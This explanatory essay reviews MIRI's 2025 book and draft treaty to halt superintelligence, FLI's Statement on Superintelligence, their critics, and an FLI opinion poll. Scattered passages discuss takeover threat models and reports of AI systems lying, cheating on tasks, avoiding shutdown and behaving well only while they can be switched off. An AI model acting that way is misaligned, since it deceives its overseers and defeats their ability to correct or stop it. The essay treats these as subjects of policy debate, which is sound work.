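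A reader of García Martínez's first account asked why she had not mentioned China, since policymakers would have to weigh slowing down for safety against speeding up to stay ahead. She replied that China did come up in her meetings, but that she had been writing about general lessons, not a script. In its American material, ControlAI answers more fully that nobody must be allowed to build superintelligence, including American companies and "foreign adversaries like China". The Canadian text follows from this position by calling for an agreement that countries could verify. The British text does not mention other countries, so a government could grant everything its signers asked for while the race to build superintelligence continued in California and Beijing.

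## MIRI's 2025 book and its draft international agreement

On 16 September 2025, Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book by Yudkowsky and Soares that MIRI had been planning since 2024. They claim that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They write that they are not exaggerating for effect, and call this "the most direct extrapolation" from the evidence. They think people can still avoid this outcome by not building superintelligence.

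Yudkowsky had sounded more resigned three years earlier. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". In the book he is no more hopeful about alignment, but he thinks governments might stop the race.

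### The argument and its critics

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observed that with a claim like this, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. The case has four premises:

1. Companies grow modern AI systems by training them. Nobody designs their inner workings or understands them well.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended.
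3. A system much smarter than humanity, with other goals, would get its way, and people would not survive.
4. There is no second attempt, because nobody would be left to make one.

Hardly anyone who knows the field disputes the first premise, which ControlAI also teaches lawmakers, but it gives the argument little support on its own. Ignorance about how a system works is dangerous mainly when its makers can't correct their mistakes. People bred friendly dogs for thousands of years, for example, without knowing any genetics.

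Human evolution is the usual illustration of how training can miss its target. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and people then used their intelligence to invent sweeteners without calories. But engineers have some advantages over natural selection, since they can choose what a model learns from, test the model, and retrain it when it misbehaves. The resulting chatbots mostly do what people ask.

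MIRI's governance researchers replied to this kind of optimism in their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published two months after the book. They point out that current models still lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. This behavior is good evidence that training works imperfectly, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human life. Scher and colleagues don't think developers are on track to solve alignment, but they argue only that success is "far from guaranteed", which they consider enough to justify a halt.

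Chess shows why a much smarter opponent would win: an amateur can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Outside chess, a superintelligence would need factories, experiments and time, and people might notice and resist. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find ways around these obstacles that nobody has foreseen. They may be right, but taking control is not the same as killing everyone, as a researcher objected to Duleba in 2024. Scher and colleagues think an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include their survival. It is easier to defend the claim that everyone would lose control than the claim that everyone would die, and loss of control would still be a reason not to build a superintelligence.

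People who expect AI to improve gradually object most to the idea that there is no second attempt. They think engineers will learn from the failures of weaker systems and use those systems to help align stronger ones. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that stronger ones would be riskier to build. Developers would also need good grounds for trusting those systems' help. Gradual progress seems a strong reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain, but it does not remove the difficulty. A system that behaves well while people can switch it off might behave differently once they can't, and nobody can test that safely in advance.

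A reader can find every premise likely and still reject the book's conclusion as overconfident. A reader who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 66% chance. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the reader would have to be almost 99% sure of each premise. Yudkowsky has long criticized calculations like this, arguing that people underrate the later steps and overlook other routes to the same result. This warning is fair, but a reader still needs some reason to be 99% sure of each premise.

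Several reviewers held similar views. A *Book Review* on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, agreed with the thesis after adding "probably" before "dies". Kraus thought the case rested on unsettled questions. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises they hadn't fully explained. Some critics who think extinction is unlikely still want countries to cooperate against the dangers of AI.

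### Why the title says "anyone"

The "anyone" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes well-intentioned developers. If nobody can control superintelligence, it makes no difference whether OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory builds it first. Alexander's Dr. Good would kill as many people as Dr. Amoral, and Aschenbrenner's two-year American lead would help only if the United States used it to solve alignment.

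It also means that a country's own ban cannot protect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make anyone else stop, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

This reasoning depends on the near certainty that many reviewers rejected. If the book claimed only that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the founders of a careful company could again tell themselves that the world is safer if they lead.

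MIRI's publications differ in how they present the risk. Its *Summary* (2026) of the agreement calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. It probably should, but a politician may also take that figure to mean a 90% chance of winning.

### The limits on training, chips and research

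MIRI's researchers had already been working on how governments might stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* set out four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI and favored building an off switch, followed later by a coordinated halt. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete legislative proposals. MIRI's writers said they were not policy experts and could say much more about what would solve the problem than about what was likely to pass. This first draft, published on the book's website, advised governments against smaller steps that only kept a later shutdown possible, because MIRI thought the situation was already out of hand.

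In the revised agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the agreement would regulate the amount of computation used in training. It would treat unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the company stated.

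| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs | Over 10^22 operations | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| The smallest training runs | Under 10^22 operations | No oversight |
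| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Over the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

An H100 is a specialized AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The authors chose the limits on chips and training to fit together. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach that level in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours.

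Companies have already trained models that exceed this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied only to models trained with a hundred times as much computation as MIRI would allow. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The authors describe their numbers as guesses, and set them low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

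Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them, remotely if necessary, for permitted work such as running an old model. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description of it. They could also require slow connections between the chips, since training currently needs much faster ones than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

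New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. Member countries would generally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

Controls on hardware would gradually stop working if research continued. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities.

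Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. The authors say they are not excited about restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading companies employ on the order of 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

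### Inspections and countries that refuse

MIRI's September draft would let a council of 15 countries order surprise inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other ten members would be elected. In the November version, the council would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to an inspection. The inspected country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and could face up to 20 such visits a year.

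The smaller council reflects where most advanced AI comes from, and neither government would probably accept being outvoted. But either of them could now veto an inspection of its own secret data center. Each could still use satellites, spies and informants, and the other members would promise the informants asylum. If those sources revealed a hidden project and its owner blocked the inspection, the other side could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or force.

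Under the draft agreement, any member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The target could be another member or a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, keep the attack proportionate and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or force regime change. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise.

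A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain a possible target after leaving.

Abecassis, one of the agreement's four authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. It resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, except that governments would agree beforehand on when sabotage was legitimate. The authors cite as precedents the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb despite sanctions.

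North Korea is the more worrying precedent, because bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues would still keep that option, because they consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. A government that believed this might reasonably sign, but one that put the risk at a few percent would probably think the agreement more dangerous than AI.

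### Objections about feasibility and abuse of power

The authors say that there is no political will for their agreement, and that the United States would give up its technological lead by joining. They outline gradual steps toward the full agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China and some exchange of information. They hope that leaders who understood the danger would want to go further.

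Even willing governments would have trouble verifying compliance. In a talk shortly before the book came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI work. Intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. The agreement's drafters are unsure about clusters of 1,000, although one of those could complete a prohibited training run in 12 days. They also think smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China. A single run slightly over the limit would not produce superintelligence, but each side would have to wonder how many such clusters the other had.

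Delaying the agreement would make it harder to monitor. The authors judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly ignore how finished models were used. That judgment becomes less safe as companies release stronger models, because the agreement would let people keep running models that already existed. If a future model could do AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, which the authors expect to be much harder.

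Readers on LessWrong also complained that the agreement had no exit plan. One participant replied that it creates a body that can change the rules, and doubted that a rival plan did any better. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success at alignment problems and agreement among experts about which methods work. They leave the details to governments and think the halt might last for decades. Keeping two rival powers cooperating for that long would be difficult, particularly if one came to think it had solved alignment.

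The same powers that would make the agreement effective could help an authoritarian government. Officials would know where every large cluster was, decide who could train a model and watch the researchers most able to object. Matthew Barnett raised this danger in 2024, before MIRI had a draft. The danger is more serious for other countries under the November version, because the United States and China could amend the agreement without their consent.

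Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse. They argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Their comparison may persuade people who think a company could control superintelligence. But it fits oddly with the book, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, those people would not be able to control the technology. Someone who accepts the book's argument would instead have to weigh the risk of oppression against the risk of extinction, and would probably accept a lot of surveillance.

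### Attention, money and policy

The book reached No. 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI reported the ranking but not the number of copies sold. It also said that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, though profit was never the purpose. Journalists at The Guardian, Bloomberg and other outlets reviewed or discussed the book, some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

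MIRI says interviews with the authors, including appearances on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's shows, received millions of views. Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed the book. So did several people in national security, an audience Duleba had particularly wanted to reach. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, called the case compelling and urged governments to act together.

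In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander noted that MIRI and more moderate campaigners each believed their own tone was better publicity. The book's place on the bestseller list is some evidence that bluntness can attract readers, but it doesn't show that the book persuaded them or that a milder book would have done worse.

Politicians also seem to have paid attention. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year. It did not name these members or credit the book with any change in the law, and it said it remained to be seen how much would turn into action. Stewart (2025), in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, reported that Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons about the race to superintelligence. Scher spoke about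 verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General. These invitations gave MIRI better access than it had in 2023, although holding a hearing does not commit a government to act.

In the fundraiser that followed, MIRI aimed for $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people and organizations gave, and 195 of them were new donors. This suggests that MIRI had found a wider audience, although returning donors provided 62 percent of the money apart from the grant. Moskovitz's later gift of $10 million was almost three times the fundraiser's total.

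MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. It planned to produce less new material and help other people use what it already had. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. A MIRI representative told potential donors that much of the plan was unlike anything it had tried before, so its past record, apart from the book, was a poor guide.

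By the autumn of 2026, MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. It said that "the global conversation on AI has begun", pointing to a resignation from Anthropic, calls within the industry for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents involving AI systems. The book may have helped people interpret these events, but it did not cause the incidents, and it is hard to say how much it influenced the resignation or the calls for a slowdown.

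The politics of the agreement had changed less. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings that July, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will for it did not yet exist. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, which it presents as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is a useful answer to people who assume that China would never negotiate, although expressing interest in governance is much easier than letting American inspectors into a data center.

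## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* five weeks after MIRI's book came out. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

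The statement was launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 12:01 a.m. in New York that day, and other news organizations followed within hours. FLI's website now gives two wrong dates. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), announced the launch as happening "today" but is now dated 27 March 2026, and its list of open letters gives 22 September 2025.

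### How the ban differs from a pause and from MIRI's plan

The six-month pause that FLI requested in 2023 would have interrupted laboratories' existing work. The proposed ban has no end date but covers only a kind of AI that did not yet exist. Hardin wrote that "rather than slowing down AI development", the signers wanted controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

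Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, also interpreted the ban narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He took it to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He pointed out that the Statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own estimate a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime.

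The word "development" complicates this, because FLI does not explain when ordinary work on a better model becomes the development of superintelligence. One reader of Mowshowitz's post signed the Statement but wanted it to cover AGI too, arguing that anyone with a true AGI could make it superhuman by adding hardware, either to speed up its thinking or to run many copies. If so, a company could legally build an AGI under the ban and then need only more chips to reach superintelligence. Another reader replied that there was probably not enough agreement yet to ban AGI.

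MIRI would halt progress earlier. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such an AGI might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. Their limits on training would therefore apply from the start.

MIRI also makes a stronger claim than FLI, since a signer of the Statement needs to believe only that scientists do not yet agree superintelligence would be safe. But FLI asks for more in another respect, because its second condition would let the public refuse even a safe superintelligence, for example to keep their jobs. FLI wrote only that nobody should lift the ban before both conditions hold, so governments could keep it afterwards. Soares signed anyway, and Mowshowitz reported that he would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

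### Different reasons for the same demand

In a short preamble, FLI wrote that companies' plans to build superintelligence in the coming decade had "raised concerns". It listed "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first, followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally human extinction. Loss of control is one of many concerns on the list, and people can sign without sharing any particular one. FLI said its purpose was to show how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence", which is a milder position than supporting a prohibition.

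In the press release, the signers gave widely different reasons for their support. The actor Stephen Fry feared "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Jon Wolfsthal, the former White House official who had endorsed MIRI's book, wanted developers to be sure, before releasing their technology, that it could not escape human control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thought the pursuit of superintelligence threatened the foundations of "our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", a complaint more about technology companies than about superintelligence.

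The signatories also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio described what scientists would have to do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the Statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considered superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also saw no need for them. If scientists ever reached a consensus on safety, the coalition would probably split, because that might satisfy Russell but would do little to satisfy Moore.

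Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put such a prohibition into practice. They expect some people who don't worry about misalignment to support a halt because it would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, war and misuse. Duleba had thought that only a fear of extinction would produce strong enough laws. There is some truth in both views, since appealing to several motives can win more votes for a ban but also makes it easier to settle for weaker measures. A government could satisfy Gordon-Levitt with rules on children's chatbots, and people worried about their jobs with a retraining program, without preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

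As in ControlAI's British statement, "national security risks" could mean an AI that nobody controls or one that China controls. But unlike the British lawmakers, FLI's signers asked for a prohibition, so they can't consistently want their own country to build superintelligence first.

The Statement also does not mention other countries, but Tristan Harris, a campaigner known for his criticism of social media, wrote in his own comment that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something much smarter than itself that it demonstrably cannot control. As evidence that the two could cooperate, he cited their agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which he said President Xi had personally asked to add to his last meeting with President Biden. The precedent is modest, since neither government had to give up a technology it was racing to build.

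### Who signed and who did not

Tegmark said in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) that earlier disputes about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". Eminent scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, were still at the top of the new list of signatories, but Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson and the musician will.i.am. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the highest-ranking officer in the American military under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

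The most surprising combination of signatories was Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. O'Brien reported that FLI had included Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Trump's supporters, even as White House staff tried to reduce limits on AI development. The short text must have made it easier for them all to sign. FLI did not ask signatories to agree on which agency should enforce a ban or what it should do about China, and Rice and Bannon would probably disagree about both.

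More people signed after the launch. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists among the signers eight Nobel laureates (up from five at the launch), seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anyone could sign online, and FLI's page *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* gave supporters ready-made posts to share and organizations a template for adding their logos.

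Tegmark also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, but he did not expect them to sign. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, noted that the signatories did not include Altman, Amodei, Musk, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman or David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Altman, Amodei and Musk had each signed a public warning in 2023, but by signing a call for prohibition, Altman would have condemned what his company was openly trying to do. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that he had said a month earlier that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

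Tegmark said he felt sorry for the executives, who were caught up in the race and felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. This approach does not require any company to stop on its own, which is sensible given what happened to the pause letter. But it depends on that government, which had published a plan called "Winning the Race" three months earlier.

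People inside the laboratories were later more willing to ask for something milder. Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help plan a slowdown. A slowdown does not require anyone to give up superintelligence as a goal.

### How many people signed

On launch day, AFP counted more than 700 signers, while The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800. Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (2025) already reported more than 1,000 that morning. FLI announced over 15,000 by the evening, after the public had begun to sign. The number was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote his post. Within weeks it passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI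 Safety Newsletter #65*, and FLI's own newsletter then reported about 65,000.

The latest total is uncertain. In July 2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. But FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 in June, exactly the same number as in February. The larger figure might include signatures that FLI had not yet checked, but that is a guess. The lower figure is safer to use, and if it is right, the great majority of signers probably joined in the first few weeks.

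Even the lower figure is more than twice the roughly 30,000 who signed the pause letter, but it is a small fraction of the public, and signing online takes little effort. The first few hundred names are better evidence of a change, because people such as Mullen and Beck risked their reputations by signing.

### Whether one sentence could become a law

Dean Ball soon criticized the Statement as silly and counterproductive, objecting that any version of the ban specific enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". Ball had recently left the White House, where he was the primary author of the AI Action Plan, according to *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode in which he debated Tegmark. He thought the danger was real, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that he considered some form of superintelligence very likely in under 20 years.

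FLI's definition of superintelligence would by itself make a ban hard to write into law. The statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the press release says only "most" such tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would therefore be banned only under the press release's definition. Neither definition provides a way to tell, before a company trains a model, whether it will qualify.

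Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. Tegmark's comparison is a good defense of signing a demand before anyone has written the law, but it is less useful as a guide to writing one. Legislators could see children in factories and could tighten a weak law after it failed, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent even the first violation if the signers are right about the technology.

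Scher and colleagues avoid having to define superintelligence by limiting computation instead, but this works only while superintelligence requires enormous training runs. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that might suddenly make the limits too high. A new kind of method might need so little computation that the agreement would fail.

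The substitute would also cover many systems that are far from superintelligent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called FLI's text a "Stop AI" letter. That is an unfair description of both the sentence people signed and MIRI's plan. But the plan would stop companies from training better general-purpose models. Many signers who were told they could have powerful tools without superintelligence may not have expected that.

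The safety condition especially bothered Ball. He did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted "until proven safe", and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed FLI included the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. He also thought nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the realistic goal was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

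FLI's statement requires consensus, and scientists can agree that a risk is small without proving it. But FLI does not specify whose opinion counts or who decides when scientists agree. The Decoder observed that AI researchers were deeply divided, with some regarding warnings about extinction as exaggerated or even strategic. Such a division would keep the ban in force, because a large worried minority could prevent a consensus. Cautious people may like that, but a company might reasonably ask what evidence could satisfy its critics. The statement also requires public buy-in. FLI's poll found support for a ban among Americans, but the statement does not specify which country's public must consent, or how.

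MIRI's conditions for ending a halt are more specific. Besides progress on alignment, Scher and colleagues suggest strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. Political leaders could also demand solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. But governments would still judge whether these conditions were met, and the public would have no formal vote. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one in case alignment proves harder.

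Ball's other objection was that a body powerful enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence would itself be dangerous. Without worldwide coordination, he argued, somebody would build it soon after it became possible. Mowshowitz summarized this as a choice between superintelligence and a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", and denied that these were the only options. Scott Alexander defended declaring a shared aim first and working out plans afterwards, and asked why the version Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball conceded that a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery made some sense.

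Someone else in the exchange pointed out that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. That is true of medicines, for example, but a country can protect its people from a dangerous medicine by banning it, even if its neighbor allows it. A national ban on superintelligence would not protect people from a system built elsewhere. A loose arrangement between countries would therefore address Ball's fear of concentrated power but not his doubt about enforcement. MIRI's agreement does more about enforcement, but it requires inspectors, limits on research and the threat of force.

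Scher and colleagues reply that many of the necessary powers already exist. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This makes the plan less novel, but it is unlikely to reassure people who think the government already has too much power. Scher and colleagues also chose a milder plan than they might have, letting countries keep their AI chips even though a country that broke the agreement could then train a dangerous model quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

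They admit that even their version might not last. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might have to choose between trusting the inspections and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Someone who had signed FLI's Statement out of concern about unemployment or civil liberties could still believe that superintelligence can be controlled, and so might choose to build it.

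### Present harms and the follow-up declaration

Harrison Dupré criticized the Statement for treating superintelligence as achievable, which some experts doubt, and for omitting the harms of existing AI, including misinformation, nonconsensual pornography and users' mental health crises. Tegmark addressed the first point in Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*, saying it was unacceptable to build superintelligence whether it was two years away or fifteen. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a ban on it would have no downside, although limits on training still would.

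In March 2026, FLI addressed present harms with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 34 principles that Bannon, Beck, Bengio and Russell also supported. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reported that the signers wanted labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined them. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House complained that FLI's efforts would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

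## What polls and experiments show about public response

FLI published an opinion poll three days before it launched the Statement, and in its press release presented the demand as something most Americans already wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It recruited them by text message and through a survey panel, weighted their answers to match the national population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Polling began two weeks after MIRI's book came out and ended before the Statement was public.

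### What FLI's poll asked

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The listed abilities included outmaneuvering human organizations and designing better AI. They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then said how they thought companies should develop each kind of AI.

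| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The widely quoted figure of 64% adds together the first two answers about superhuman AI. The pollster's summary describes people who chose the second answer as wanting confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes them as wanting "scientific agreement", which is closer to the Statement's condition. Neither version mentions a legal ban, but the difference matters because a company head who promised careful testing could easily accept the pollster's version.

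FLI overstated another result even more. In the press release, Hardin wrote that only 5% of Americans supported "the current status quo of unregulated development", and Tegmark said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 5% wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". About another 11% wanted superhuman AI to go through normal business processes, which describes what American companies were doing at least as well as the 5%'s position does. Tegmark counted these people as opponents of a race, along with everyone who gave an ambiguous answer or was unsure.

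When respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the AI is safe, so at least 37% supported both. Among the 15% who scored lowest on a test of AI knowledge, 39% supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone make up nearly 6% of the sample, more than all the respondents who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Many respondents had probably never thought about these questions and agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

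FLI also emphasized that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among high scorers on the knowledge test, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test partly measured worry. It gave credit, for example, for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and someone who believes this has more reason to be afraid. The pattern was different when respondents rated their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI.

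Many people accept both a reason to develop superhuman AI and a reason not to, even though the two compete in theory. This may be the poll's most useful result for campaigners, though FLI did not put it in its headlines. Of all respondents, 66% thought the possibility of AI "becoming impossible to control" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 59% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop it, so at least a quarter must accept both. Among people with high knowledge scores, the figures were 77% and 65%, so at least 42% of them accept both.

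Potential extinction also scored 66%, and concentration of power in whoever creates the technology scored 65%. Duleba and her critics had argued over whether to warn of extinction or of something less final. These ratings don't suggest that the public finds extinction a weaker reason than loss of control, but they don't measure which warning would change people's minds.

Respondents were less hopeful than FLI about stopping superhuman AI. 67% expected somebody to develop it, and only 23% expected the government or technical obstacles to prevent it.

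### How wording and sponsorship affect the answers

An advocacy group can shape a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing what people read before they answer, what answers they can give, and which results go in the press release. FLI's description was fairly balanced, and FLI encouraged independent researchers to do more surveys, but its summary of the results was less careful than its questions.

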